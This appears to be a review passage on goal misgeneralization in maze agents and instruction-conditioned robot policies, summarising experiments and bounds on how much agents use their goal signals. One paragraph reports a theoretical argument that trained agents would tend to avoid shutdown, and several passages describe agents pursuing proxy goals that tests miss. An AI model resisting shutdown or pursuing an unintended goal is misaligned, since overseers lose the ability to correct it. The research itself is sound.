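In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues tested whether an agent would learn to pursue its target's colour or its shape. They trained the agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so that position favoured neither feature. They then gave it mazes with a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time over 102 trials, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem. The agent seemed to have learned the target's colour rather than its shape.

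Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents to find out why agents preferred a yellow gem to a red line. They noticed that shrinking the image to the agent's resolution had made lines invisible about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time. They redrew the objects in pure colours and used a small maze without dead ends. Most of their first 100 agents still preferred the yellow gem, but when they replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line.

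This happens because the network receives the image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and yellow is a high value in both the red and the green grid. An agent can detect a yellow line through either grid and earn the full reward. On a black background, a red line does not appear in the green grid, so an agent that relies on green detects only the yellow gem. To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek gave 100 agents a choice between a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. How strongly an agent favoured green over red accounted for just over half the variation in its choices between the yellow gem and the red line (R² = 0.56). The researchers had expected a stronger relationship, and one agent's choices suggested that it might have learned the shape.

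These agents were trained the same way and differed only in the random seed, which set the network's initial weights and the levels it trained on. Only one of 512 agents trained to reach a white line both navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Testing a single trained agent can therefore miss goals that the same procedure would produce with another seed.

### Predicting preferences from training history

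The goals an agent learned earlier in training also affect what it pursues. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in small random mazes to reach an object with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross. The reward was 1 for reaching the object and −0.1 for every other step. They trained twelve agents on one object each, then trained copies of these on a second object, which gave 96 two-stage agents. They later added agents whose mazes also contained a distractor, a second object that gave no reward, for a total of 298.

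To test the agents, they placed two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. There were 24 objects, including a colour and two shapes that had never been goals, and therefore 276 pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair. The researchers then asked whether a single score V for each object could summarise an agent's choices, as Elo ratings do for chess players:

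P(A before B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400)).

They fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs, and the scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. The agents' preferences were this consistent even though training never required them to rank objects. Most of the test objects were new to the 108 original agents, and none of their training mazes had contained a choice.

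Shape usually influenced these choices more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest effect and black the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained on a red diamond chose mainly by colour. This result is compatible with the yellow-gem experiment, because the red, green and blue objects here each used one image channel, whereas an agent could detect a yellow target through either of two. Brown and Young, who used convolutional networks, also note that other researchers have found a bias towards shape in such networks.

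Agents kept preferences they had learned in the first stage of training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature was rewarded in the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger in the second stage, and it learned less about the new one. For example, an agent trained on a red object of another shape and then on a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

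Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model that has one adjustable number for each of the ten colours and shapes, collected in a vector w. An object's value is V = φ·Sw, where φ here is a list of ones and zeros that marks the object's features. The matrix S sets how fast each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects the others. The model simulates each training stage by raising the value of that stage's goal until it reaches a ceiling, 1/τ. For mazes without a distractor, the result is approximately

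w_new = w_old + [(1/τ − V_old) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] · Sᵀφ,

where φ describes the new goal and V_old is its value before the stage begins.

A simplified case shows what the formula implies. Suppose the ceiling is 1 and all features start at zero and learn independently at the same rate. Training on a red diamond gives red and diamond 0.5 each. A red cross is then already worth 0.5 because it is red, so training on it adds only another 0.5, split equally between red and cross. Red ends at 0.75, diamond stays at 0.5, and cross gets 0.25, half of what it would have had if the agent had trained only on the red cross. The red diamond is now worth 1.25 and the red cross 1, so the agent here would prefer its old goal to the new one.

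The full model has 57 fitted parameters, which all 298 agents share. It identified the preferred object in 87.71% of clear cases, though on the same data used to fit it. The figure falls to 79.03% when the model predicts only the choice between the two objects, leaving out the chance that the agent reaches neither. The model's average error was only slightly higher under cross-validation. A version that used only the last training stage got 77.28% on the first measure, while one that ignored the order of the stages got 87.10%. Knowing what the agent trained on therefore matters much more than knowing the order, at least for two stages.

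Brown and Young trained each agent with a single random seed. Given how much the seed mattered for Ramanauskas and Şimşek, the averages over many agents are more trustworthy than any individual example. Brown and Young also tested only one type of network and one algorithm, in mazes where a goal is a colour and a shape.

### Goals that the signal states only in part

A policy that receives a goal signal can still have implicit goals, because the signal contains no information about the aspects of the state that φ, the function from states to goals, discards. The goal signal 12 does not specify the delivery robot's route or speed, or whether it may scrape the walls. The robot's training determines which route it takes and how fast it goes.

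Suppose the reward includes a penalty for hitting the carts that stand in the corridors. Avoiding carts is then an implicit goal, rewarded but not stated, and the robot can learn a proxy for it, as the CoinRun agent did for the coin. If every cart in training stood against the left wall, keeping right would earn the same reward as avoiding carts. A robot that learned to keep right could then hit a cart left on the right side of the corridor on its way to room 12. A test that checked only whether the parcel arrived would record a success. If the reward had no penalty for hitting carts, the collision would result from misspecification.

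Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023), in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, studied a simple environment in which explicit conditioning could specify some goals but not others. The agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and the researchers often could not explain an agent's choice. They propose that subtle features of the environment determine the choice, and they call this implicit goal conditioning. If they are right, these features act as a second goal signal that nobody designed, so changing one could change what the agent pursues while its stated goal stays the same.

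In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a maze agent that received no goal signal. Langosco and colleagues had trained it with the cheese always in a 5 × 5 region at the top right. Mini and colleagues tested it in about 5,000 mazes where the path forked, with the cheese one way and the corner the other. The agent went to the cheese in 71.4% of them, which is therefore the accuracy of always predicting "cheese". Predictions based on three distances were right 82.4% of the time. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese helped predict the agent's choice even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps. Walls can put nearby cheese many steps away, so this suggests that the agent responded partly to how close the cheese looked.

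### Can researchers find the goal inside the network?

An explicit goal has a known place in the input, where an operator can change it. To change an implicit goal without retraining, researchers first have to find where the network represents it, if it does so at all.

Mini and colleagues examined the activity about halfway through the maze network, which at each step forms 128 grids of 16 × 16 numbers, called channels. By eye, they identified eleven channels in which high values followed the position of the cheese. To test whether these channels affected behaviour, they replaced the channels' values with values recorded in a different maze. This changed the agent's most likely move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore mainly carry the cheese's position, although they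 also influence behaviour in some other way.

The researchers could redirect the agent by setting one of the 32,768 numbers at that point in the network to a high value. The agent often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. But the method worked less well for places far from the route to the top right corner, and sometimes the agent ignored the edit, as it sometimes ignored cheese. Editing all eleven channels helped slightly. Moving the cheese itself worked better still, which suggests that the researchers had found only part of the network's representation of the cheese. The agent also still tended to head for the corner.

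An agent with several targets behaved differently. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, describes an agent trained on a game with up to three keys. Locked doors forced it to collect them in the order blue, green, red before it could reach a gem. In a test maze without locks, it could go straight to any of the four objects, but it took the blue key first 93% of the time. The order had become part of the agent's goal, even though it was no longer needed.

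In this network, the same channels were active for every key, at different levels. Adding 4.8 to every value in one layer made the agent go for the green key first 94% of the time, while subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key 52% of the time. The researchers could not predict which amount would produce which target. These changes also push the network into states it would not normally reach, so it may be responding through a different mechanism from the one it ordinarily uses to choose a key.

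A second intervention stayed within the normal range of values. Strongly negative values marked the parts of the maze that the agent had yet to visit, and they rose towards zero as it collected each object. When the researchers set the values to zero in chosen regions, the agent avoided those regions in every test, although nothing blocked its way. It still avoided the regions after the researchers shuffled the objects, whichever key the regions then contained. The edit controlled where the agent went, but the researchers could use it to send the agent to a particular key only if they knew where that key was.

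## Why does a goal in the input not settle what the policy will pursue?

A designer can give the delivery robot a room number so it doesn't have to guess its destination from which doors are open. The robot's actions can then depend on the goal, but training may still produce a robot that ignores the number. The argument for this has four steps and doesn't depend on a flaw in the reward.

1. A policy's training return depends only on how it acts on the pairs of state and goal that come up in training.
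2. If two policies act alike on all of those pairs, they pass through the same states equally often and earn the same return.
3. A network also produces an action for pairs that never came up, and there the two policies may differ.
4. The return is the same for both, so it cannot favour either. Which one emerges depends on the network's architecture, its initial weights, the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) and the order of the data.

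Adding a goal signal does not rule out any policy, because the network can give the signal no weight. When the robot receives a number as well as its camera images, it can still learn anything it could have learned from the images alone.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, express a similar idea in terms of goals. Their *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function under which the trained agent's action is the best one in each state it visited during training. For CoinRun, the set includes rewards for reaching the coin and rewards for reaching the end of the level. They add that rearranging the rewards of unvisited states never takes a reward function out of the set, but this holds only if the agent could not have reached those states during training. Otherwise, a large reward in one of them could make an untried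 action the best. The definition also covers goal-conditioned policies if the state and the goal signal are treated as one larger state, and the set can then include reward functions that do not depend on the signal.

### Three policies with a perfect score

Consider a room with a red button and a blue button. A command names one of the two colours, each equally often, and the agent earns 1 for pressing the button of that colour. A lamp on the wall always shows the colour in the command, and the red button is always on the left. Three policies earn the full reward in every training episode:

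- Policy A presses the button that matches the lamp.
- Policy B goes left when the command is "red" and right when it is "blue".
- Policy C presses the button of the colour named in the command.

The table shows which button each policy presses when the designer wants red.

| Situation | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | Red | Red | Red |
| Command blank, lamp red | Red | No rule | No rule |
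| Command "red", lamp blue | Blue | Red | Red |
| Command "red", lamp red, buttons swapped | Red | Blue | Red |
| Command "red", lamp blue, buttons swapped | Blue | Blue | Red |

Policy A is a *goal-blind policy*, which means that its actions do not depend on the command it receives. It takes a *scene shortcut* by doing the task that the scene suggests, whatever the command is. Policy B uses the command, but it takes an *instruction shortcut*. It responds to the word "red" with a movement that worked in training, whatever the present scene shows.

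Blanking the command identifies policy A, which still presses the correct button every time. Policies B and C have no rule for a blank and will be correct about half the time, so a fall in the score does not show that a policy understood the colour word. Swapping the buttons identifies policy B, but policy A passes that test. If a tester changes the lamp and the buttons together, policies A and B press the same wrong button for different reasons, so the result does not show which shortcut the agent learned.

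### What tips the balance

Langosco and colleagues attribute goal misgeneralization mostly to the *inductive biases* of the model and the training algorithm, meaning whatever makes some solutions easier to learn than others. In the button room, the lamp is a patch of colour, and a network can match it to a button by comparing pixel values. The command is a word that has no meaning to an untrained network. Policy B has to connect two words with two directions but needs no information about the buttons. Policy C has to connect the words with colours and then find the right button, so it seems the hardest to learn, at least for a network that starts with no knowledge of language.

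Chance also affects which goal a policy pursues. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained maze agents that differed only in their random seed, yet some preferred a green line to a yellow gem and others preferred the gem. Most were still competent in the test mazes. A trained agent took about 4 steps on average to reach an object, compared with 96 for an agent that moved at random.

The same thing happens in other kinds of machine learning. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many predictors that do equally well on fresh data from the training distribution. They retrained systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed. Copies of a system with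 equivalent scores on ordinary evaluations behaved differently on stress tests, which probe behaviour that those evaluations miss.

They distinguish this from a *structural* failure, in which the best predictor on the training data has to rely on a misleading feature. For example, a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they considered cancerous. The marks reflected the doctors' judgement, which may have drawn on information missing from the image, so a network that ignored them would have scored worse. The button room would have a structural problem if a speech recogniser misheard one command in ten while the lamp always showed the colour the speaker wanted. Policy C would then score 90%, while policy A, which ignores the command, would score 100% and earn the higher return.

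When policies do tie, predicting what an agent will pursue requires an assumption about how training selects among them. Krakovna and Kramar assume that every goal in the training-compatible set is equally likely. They also assume, among other things, a high discount factor and a new situation from which the agent cannot return to any training state. They conclude that in such a situation most of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, because it can collect a reward repeatedly in a state it can revisit but only once in the shutdown state. Most of the maze agents chose the yellow gem over the red line, which suggests that the selection is far from even. A real network's biases could therefore make the shutdown-avoiding goals more or less likely than the theorem's uniform draw implies.

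### How much can the command add?

The *action-goal information*, written I(A;G|S), measures how much the goal tells about the right action once the state is known. In this formula A stands for the action, not for policy A. G is the command, and S is everything else the agent observes, including the lamp. By definition,

I(A;G|S) = H(G|S) − H(G|S,A).

H(G|S) is the *conditional entropy* of the command, or how uncertain it remains to somebody who can see only the scene. The unit is the bit, and the outcome of a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. H(G|S,A) is the uncertainty that remains when that person also sees the correct action. It cannot be negative, so

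I(A;G|S) ≤ H(G|S).

The command cannot add more information about the action than the scene leaves open about the command. With no lamp in the room, the scene leaves the full 1 bit open. With a lamp that always agrees with the command, it leaves nothing open, and the command adds 0 bits. If the lamp agrees 95% of the time for each colour, then

H(G|S) = −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.286 bits.

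The action-goal information reaches this limit because pressing the correct button reveals the command. Policy A ignores the command, so its action-goal information is zero instead of 0.286 bits, but it still earns 95% of the reward.

This quantity describes the training data, so it cannot be used to tell which policy the agent has learned. Policy C's presses depend only on the command, but in the original room its action-goal information is still zero, because the lamp predicts those presses perfectly. To tell policy C from policy A, a tester has to break the connection between the lamp and the command.

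A high value does not guarantee that the agent learns the intended meaning either. If the designer removes the lamp, the command carries the full bit and policy A is no longer possible. Policy B still earns a perfect score, because "go left" uses the bit just as fully as "press red".

### The cost of ignoring an instruction

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, apply this bound to *vision-language-action models* (VLAs). These are robot policies built on a pretrained vision-language model, and they take images and an instruction and output movements. Imitation training penalises such a policy for giving a low probability to the demonstrator's movement a, given the image v and the instruction ℓ. The lowest average loss that any policy can reach is the entropy that remains in the movement:

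- with the instruction, L_VLA = H(a|v,ℓ);
- without the instruction, L_VA = H(a|v).

The difference between the two is I(a;ℓ|v), which cannot exceed H(ℓ|v). If the images leave at most ε of uncertainty about the instruction, then

L_VLA ≤ L_VA ≤ L_VLA + ε.

A policy that ignores the command can therefore come within ε of the best possible loss. In the room with the 95% lamp, the best policy without access to the command assigns probability 0.95 to the button that matches the lamp. Its average loss is 0.286 bits, while a policy that uses the command can reach 0.

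Xu and colleagues argue that ε is small in most robot datasets. A demonstration may contain hundreds of images but has only one instruction, and similar images rarely appear with different instructions. If a drawer is in view, for example, the instruction probably involves opening or closing it. They assume this without estimating ε, and the assumption will fit some datasets better than others. In one of their simulated benchmarks, each scene has four objects and the robot has to pick up one chosen at random, so before the arm moves, the image leaves 2 bits of uncertainty about which object it is.

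The bound is also an average over images, so it can be small even when the instruction matters a lot. Suppose each demonstration has 100 images, and only the first five don't show which of the four objects the robot should pick up. In the other 95, the arm is already heading for the right one. The average uncertainty is 5 × 2/100 = 0.1 bits per image. A policy that ignores the instruction could come within 0.1 bits of the best possible loss and still pick up the wrong object three times out of four.

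A small penalty for ignoring the instruction does not prove that a network will ignore it. If ε is above zero, using the instruction still lowers the loss, so gradient descent has some tendency to make the network use it. *APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) restates the bound and also argues that training is biased towards the vision-only policy because that policy is simpler, at least when the part of the network that generates movements starts from random weights. This added premise is plausible and consistent with the robots that ignore unfamiliar instructions, but it does not follow from the bound.

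### When training includes disagreements

Policies A and C tie only if the lamp always agrees with the command during training. If the lamp and the command disagree in 5% of training episodes, policy C earns 100% of the possible reward and policy A earns 95%. A perfect optimiser would then not settle on a policy that ignores the command, because no such policy can be the best on the training data.

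Training may stop before it reaches the best policy, and how soon the policy learns to follow the command depends on how easily the network can read each input. A simple model of this has one weight for the command and one for the lamp. Both inputs are +1 for red and −1 for blue, and a higher weighted sum makes the model more likely to press red. The model learns by imitating correct presses. At first, the updates to the lamp's weight are 0.9 times as large as those to the command's, because the lamp is right in 95% of episodes and wrong in 5%. This model therefore relies more on the command from the beginning.

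Suppose the lamp is easier to read, represented by an input of +2 or −2. At first, the lamp's contribution to the sum grows 3.6 times as fast as the command's. The model is soon nearly always right when the two agree, so those episodes change it little, and it learns to follow the command mostly from the 5% of episodes in which they disagree. With enough training, the model still ends up following the command. But it scores close to 95% early on, and a designer who is satisfied with that may stop training before then.

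Good performance on most episodes can hide the problem. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested their trained policies separately on non-distinguishing levels, where the proxy goal and the true goal call for the same behaviour, and on distinguishing levels, where they call for different behaviour. In two of their three environments, every training method produced high returns on the non-distinguishing levels, whatever mix of levels it had trained on. In the third, the only exception was when training included none of these levels. On the distinguishing levels, the policies that missed the true goal still collected the proxy reward, which shows that they remained capable but pursued the wrong goal.

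If the red button is always on the left, episodes in which the lamp and the command disagree do not distinguish policy B from policy C. To distinguish them, the designer would also have to swap the buttons in some episodes. Even then, training would not determine what the agent does when there is a third button or when a command names two colours.

### Distant goals and the next action

Hindsight relabelling can weaken a policy's use of its goal, and this is harder to see because every relabelled record is accurate. The designer chooses how far ahead in the trajectory the substitute goal may lie. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (Zhou, Dong and Kao, 2026) shows that goals taken from further ahead carry less information about the next action.

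Let S_t be the current state, A_t the action taken there, and S_{t+k} and S_{t+k′} the states reached k and k′ steps later, where k′ is larger than k. If the behaviour in the data depends only on the current state, then

I(A_t; S_{t+k} | S_t) − I(A_t; S_{t+k′} | S_t) = I(A_t; S_{t+k} | S_t, S_{t+k′}) ≥ 0.

The more distant state never contains more information about the earlier action than the nearer state does, because once the nearer state is known, what happens afterwards does not depend on how the agent got there. The right-hand side is the information about the action that the nearer state contains and the more distant one does not.

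The loss is above zero when two intermediate states indicate different first actions but can both lead to the same later state. This can happen when an agent corrects a mistake and ends up where it would have been anyway, or when a task can be done in several orders. Suppose a demonstrator puts three cubes in their places in random order. The state after the first placement shows which cube came first, which is log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits of information. The finished arrangement is the same for all six orders, so using it as the goal gives the policy no information about which cube to pick up first.

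Designers usually relabel with goals drawn at random from many distances. Zhou and colleagues show that the action-goal information is then at most its average over those distances, and that shifting the mix towards longer distances cannot raise this limit. The assumption about behaviour is restrictive, since a human demonstrator's next movement may also depend on a plan that the current state does not show.

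A second theorem compares two policies. One is the target that a common type of RL algorithm aims for when it learns from a fixed dataset:

π\*(a|s,g) ∝ p(a|s,g) · exp(Q(s,a,g)/α).

Here p(a|s,g) is how often action a appears in the relabelled data for state s and goal g, and Q is the critic's estimate. The temperature α sets how much the critic counts, with a smaller α giving it more influence. The other policy, β(a|s), copies how often each action appears in state s and ignores the goal. The theorem states that

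E[D_TV(π\*, β)²] ≤ E[Δ_Q(S,G)²]/(8α²) + I(A;G|S).

D_TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of actions. It runs from 0 for identical policies to 1 for policies that never choose the same action. Δ_Q is the gap between the critic's highest and lowest estimates among the actions in the data. The target policy must therefore nearly ignore the goal if the critic gives the actions similar estimates *and* the goal adds little information about the actions.

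The proof uses the relabelled data as an intermediate step between π\* and β. The critic's influence determines how far π\* can be from p, which gives the first term. The distance from p to β depends on how much the goal changes the action probabilities, which gives the second term.

The button room with the 95% lamp illustrates the second term if the agent learns only by imitation, without the critic. The theorem uses natural logarithms, so 0.286 bits becomes 0.199, which is the upper bound on the average squared distance. The actual average is 0.0475. Policies that follow the command and policies that ignore it differ little on these data, although they press opposite buttons whenever the lamp is wrong.

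### An oracle planner separates distance from difficulty

Both theorems are about averages over the training data. They do not imply that a policy trained partly on distant goals must get worse at nearby ones, because a perfect learner could use the goal when it is close and rely on it less when it is far away. Whether real networks do this has to be tested experimentally.

A policy may fail to reach a distant goal because doing so takes a longer run of correct actions, so ordinary tests can't isolate the effect of the goals used in training. Zhou and colleagues therefore used an oracle planner, a program that knows an optimal route and gives the policy one subgoal after another, each a fixed number of steps ahead. Each comparison kept the task and the distance to the next subgoal the same and changed only the goals used in training.

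They did this in simulated manipulation tasks with two, three or four cubes or a scene of mixed objects. They varied the training goals in three ways: making distant goals more common while still allowing every distance, changing the maximum distance, and replacing a quarter, half or three quarters of the goals with unrelated states from the dataset. As distant goals became more common, policies trained by imitation became much worse at reaching nearby subgoals. RL policies also got worse, but by a smaller amount that depended on the algorithm and the type of policy.

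Some policies still did well after training on a mix that included distant goals, as long as nearby goals remained common enough, so distance did not fully explain the results. Unrelated goals made every algorithm perform worse. An unrelated state carries no information about the recorded action, so this result supports the explanation based on information.

The researchers then calculated how much each policy's action changes for a tiny change in each input number, and what share of the total response came from the goal. They did this for 1,024 random pairs of state and goal at each of several distances. Training on more distant goals reduced the goal's share at every distance tested, including the shortest, and increased the current state's share. The goal's share fell in both imitation and RL policies, and it collapsed in the imitation policies. Replacing goals with unrelated states had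 a similar effect.

Zhou and colleagues stress that this measure of sensitivity is local and does not estimate the action-goal information. A policy that switches sharply between "left" and "right" at some value of the goal depends completely on the goal, but hardly responds to tiny changes anywhere else. Low sensitivity can also be appropriate, since a small shift in where a cube should end up need not affect how the robot reaches for it. The better evidence of a fault is that policies became both less sensitive to *nearby* goals and worse at reaching them. Some causal support comes from an intervention the researchers call Sobolev bootstrapping, which improved performance by training long-distance policies to respond to the state as a short-distance policy does.

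### Why reinforcement learning suffers less than imitation

An imitation policy can learn only from which actions appear in the data with which goals, so it has only the second term of the theorem to learn from. It copies wrong turns that the recorded agents later corrected, whereas an RL algorithm's critic gives those turns a lower value. The critic can therefore train the policy which way to turn for a given goal even when the recorded actions do not show it.

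A critic helps less when the routes to the same state are equally good. If all six orders of placing three cubes take the same time, no cube is a better first choice for reaching the finished arrangement. A policy loses nothing by ignoring this distant goal when it chooses its first cube. But it fails if it also ignores a planner's subgoal of placing one particular cube next.

The critic's advantage also shrinks as the goal gets further away. Under a sparse reward and a discount factor of 0.99, an action that costs two extra steps lowers the value by about 0.017 when the goal is 15 steps away. When the goal is 500 steps away, the action lowers the value by only about 0.00013, and a critic's errors can easily be larger than that. Both terms of the bound therefore fall with distance, and RL only delays the loss of goal information. Zhou and colleagues found that the best range of training distances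 depended strongly on the training objective, so a range that suits an RL algorithm may work poorly for imitation.

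## Do instruction-conditioned robots follow the instruction, the scene or a remembered place?

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) usually learn by imitation, without a critic. The information bound shows that such a policy can ignore its instruction with little increase in training loss, but not that any real policy does so. Researchers test this by leaving out the instruction, making it conflict with some feature of the scene, asking for a different object, or moving the object it names.

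Most of these tests build on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm moves household objects. Its four main suites have ten tasks each. In Spatial, the robot picks up a particular black bowl, such as the one on the stove. In Object, it puts a grocery item in a basket. The tasks in Goal differ but share one arrangement of objects, and the tasks in Long have two parts. Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained model, training it further on a smaller set of demonstrations of these tasks, and then test it on the same tasks. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, point out that the test scenes differ from the training scenes only by barely visible shifts in the objects' positions. Many models succeed more than 90% of the time. A robot could do this by finding the object that the instruction names, by recognising the scene, or by connecting the instruction with a place it remembers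 from training.

### Taking the instruction away

In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a VLA from images alone, with the instruction hidden throughout. On 24 tabletop tasks from RoboCasa, another simulated benchmark, it succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for a model that also received instructions. They then repeated the comparison on LIBERO, training on all four suites together.

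| Suite | Trained with instructions | Trained on images only |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

In the first three suites, each scene has only one task, so a policy that recognises the scene can identify the task without the instruction. In Goal, the task in the same scene could be to put the bowl in the drawer or on the stove. *LangGap* (Hou and Zhao, 2026) shows that if a scene is used for k tasks equally often, a policy that ignores the instruction can succeed at most 1/k of the time. For the ten tasks in Goal, this limit is 10%, almost exactly what the image-only model scored.

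Success on the Object suite is therefore not evidence that a robot follows instructions, since a model that never received any did just as well. These results also do not show that a model trained with instructions ignores them. It must use them on the Goal suite, because no policy could reach 97.4% there without them, but it might use them only to choose among ten remembered movements, as policy B did in the button room.

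In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten normally trained models by varying seven aspects of their inputs at test time, including the lighting, the camera position and the wording of the instruction. Rewording the instruction caused the second-smallest average drop in success, 25.3 percentage points. A model might cope with new wording because it understands language well, because it picks out a few keywords, or because it doesn't use the instruction much. Fei and colleagues consider keywords an unlikely explanation, since some of their rewordings replaced the keywords.

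They then left the instruction blank. OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned version of the open-source model OpenVLA, did about as well as before on the Object suite, but its success rate fell substantially on Long. Fei and colleagues suggest that longer tasks depend more on the instruction. But Lian and colleagues' image-only model scored 86.0% on Long, so the images in that suite contain most of the necessary information. OpenVLA-OFT may have done worse partly because its training included no blank instructions. In a similar test, Zhou and colleagues replaced a request for salad dressing with "fdsgfdsgsd", and the robot still went for the salad dressing, making nearly the same movements as before.

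Fei and colleagues conclude that models tend to ignore instructions completely, which is too strong for some of the models they tested. When only the wording of the instruction changed, OpenVLA lost 49.7 points and π0 lost 33.2, whereas a policy that ignored it would have lost nothing. The instruction therefore affected what these models did, even if they did not use it as intended. When Fei and colleagues replaced all the images with black frames, success fell to nearly zero in the models they tested this way, so those models were not replaying a fixed movement without looking.

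### Setting the scene against the instruction

A test with a blank instruction shows whether a robot can do the task from the scene alone, but not which input it follows when the instruction and the scene conflict. To create such a conflict, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, took two tasks from the Spatial suite that required picking up bowls in different places, and filmed each task's demonstrations from a different camera angle. During training, the camera angle always matched the instruction. In the test, they also paired the instruction for one task with the camera angle of the other. The angle has no bearing on which bowl the robot should pick up, and was informative in training only because it was always paired with the same task.

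They counted a *shortcut* whenever the gripper was closer to the wrong bowl's location than to the right one's when it first closed. The table gives their results for the largest difference in camera angle, averaged over three random seeds.

| Model | Success, angle and instruction as in training | Success, crossed | Shortcuts, crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% |
| SmolVLA-VLM | 34% | 4% | 17% |
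| SmolVLA-V1 | 37% | 4% | 45% |
| MiniVLA | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| π0 | 70% | 0% | 99% |
| π0.5 | 66% | 0% | 100% |

All six models fail the crossed test when judged by success alone. MiniVLA, π0 and π0.5 took the scene shortcut, going for the wrong bowl nearly every time because the camera angle suggested that task. SmolVLA never went for the wrong bowl, although it completed only a tenth of the crossed episodes. Its failures look more like capability failures, in which the new combination of angle and instruction disrupted its movements.

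The same split appeared in a second simulator, where a two-armed robot had to place a cube on a mat to its left or right, and each instruction was paired with a background colour during training. In crossed episodes, SmolVLA never took the shortcut, but its success rate fell from 98% with the original pairings to 5%. The four other models tested took the shortcut every time.

To find out why models trained on the same demonstrations differ so much, Gerigk and colleagues also built several versions of SmolVLA with different *backbones*, the pretrained vision-language models inside VLAs. SmolVLA-V1 uses an older version of SmolVLA's original backbone, another version uses PaliGemma, which is also π0's backbone, and a third uses Qwen2.5-VL. The PaliGemma version was the most prone to shortcuts. Qwen2.5-VL had the best average score of these backbones on general vision-language benchmarks, but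 the robot policy built on it had a low success rate and took many shortcuts. SmolVLA is much smaller than π0 and π0.5 and did better than both. So neither size nor general ability predicted which models would follow the instruction, at least among these few backbones and on two tasks.

Pretraining on robot movements seems to matter too. SmolVLA-VLM has the same backbone as SmolVLA, but the part that produces movements starts from random weights. Its shortcut rate averages 17% with a standard deviation of 28 points, which would fit one seed producing shortcuts in about half the crossed episodes and two seeds producing none. As with the maze agents that preferred different objects, a single training run could have been misleading.

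Counting shortcuts requires many test episodes, so the researchers also devised a measure that needs only the first image of each. Let h(x) be the average activity in the last layer of the part that produces movements, given a crossed input x. Let c_task be the average of the same quantity over training images from the task that the instruction names, with the angle and instruction as in training, and let c_cue be the corresponding average for the task that the camera angle suggests. The *action margin* is

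m(x) = (‖h(x) − c_task‖ − ‖h(x) − c_cue‖) / ‖c_task − c_cue‖,

where ‖·‖ is the ordinary distance between two lists of numbers. If the crossed input is 3 units from c_task and 1 unit from c_cue, and the two averages are 4 units apart, the margin is 0.5. A positive value means that the network's activity is closer to what the camera angle suggests, and a negative value means that it is closer to what the instruction requests.

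Ranking the 21 combinations of seven models and three angle differences by action margin gave nearly the same order as ranking them by shortcut rate (Kendall's τ = 0.83, where 1 means identical order). The margin could help a developer choose a backbone without running the robot, but only for a known cue, because someone has to prepare the crossed inputs.

The margin also helps show where the shortcut arises. The researchers blocked the movement part from reading the images or the instruction, one layer at a time, and measured how the margin changed. In the three models they examined this way, information from the images shifted the activity towards the cue in early layers. In SmolVLA, information from the instruction shifted it back in later layers. In the models more prone to shortcuts, the instruction had only a weak corrective effect or even shifted the activity further towards the cue.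 A misleading cue can therefore influence a model's early layers without stopping the model from following the instruction, if later layers correct for it.

### Requesting another object, or moving the one requested

A more ordinary test than crossing camera angles is to leave the scene unchanged and ask the robot to do something else there. Hou and Zhao wrote 59 such requests for LIBERO scenes and checked in the simulator that each was physically possible. π0.5 succeeded in 93.8% of episodes on the original 40 tasks but in 21.4% on the new ones. It failed in all 260 episodes where the request changed the destination, for example from the plate to the stove. Where the request changed the object, success averaged 29.3% but ranged from 0% to 80% across tasks.

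Fei and colleagues ran a similar test, changing the instruction from "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce". The success rate fell to nearly zero, and the robot usually kept performing the original task. Zhou and colleagues changed the object while leaving the instruction the same. When they swapped a bottle of salad dressing for a can of soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle altogether, the gripper closed on the empty spot where the bottle usually stood.

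Two different policies could produce these failures. The robot may recognise the scene and do the task it learned there, or it may use the instruction but go to where the named object stood in training. Moving the object doesn't show which policy the robot has, because both send the arm to the object's old position, whether that spot is now empty or holds something else.

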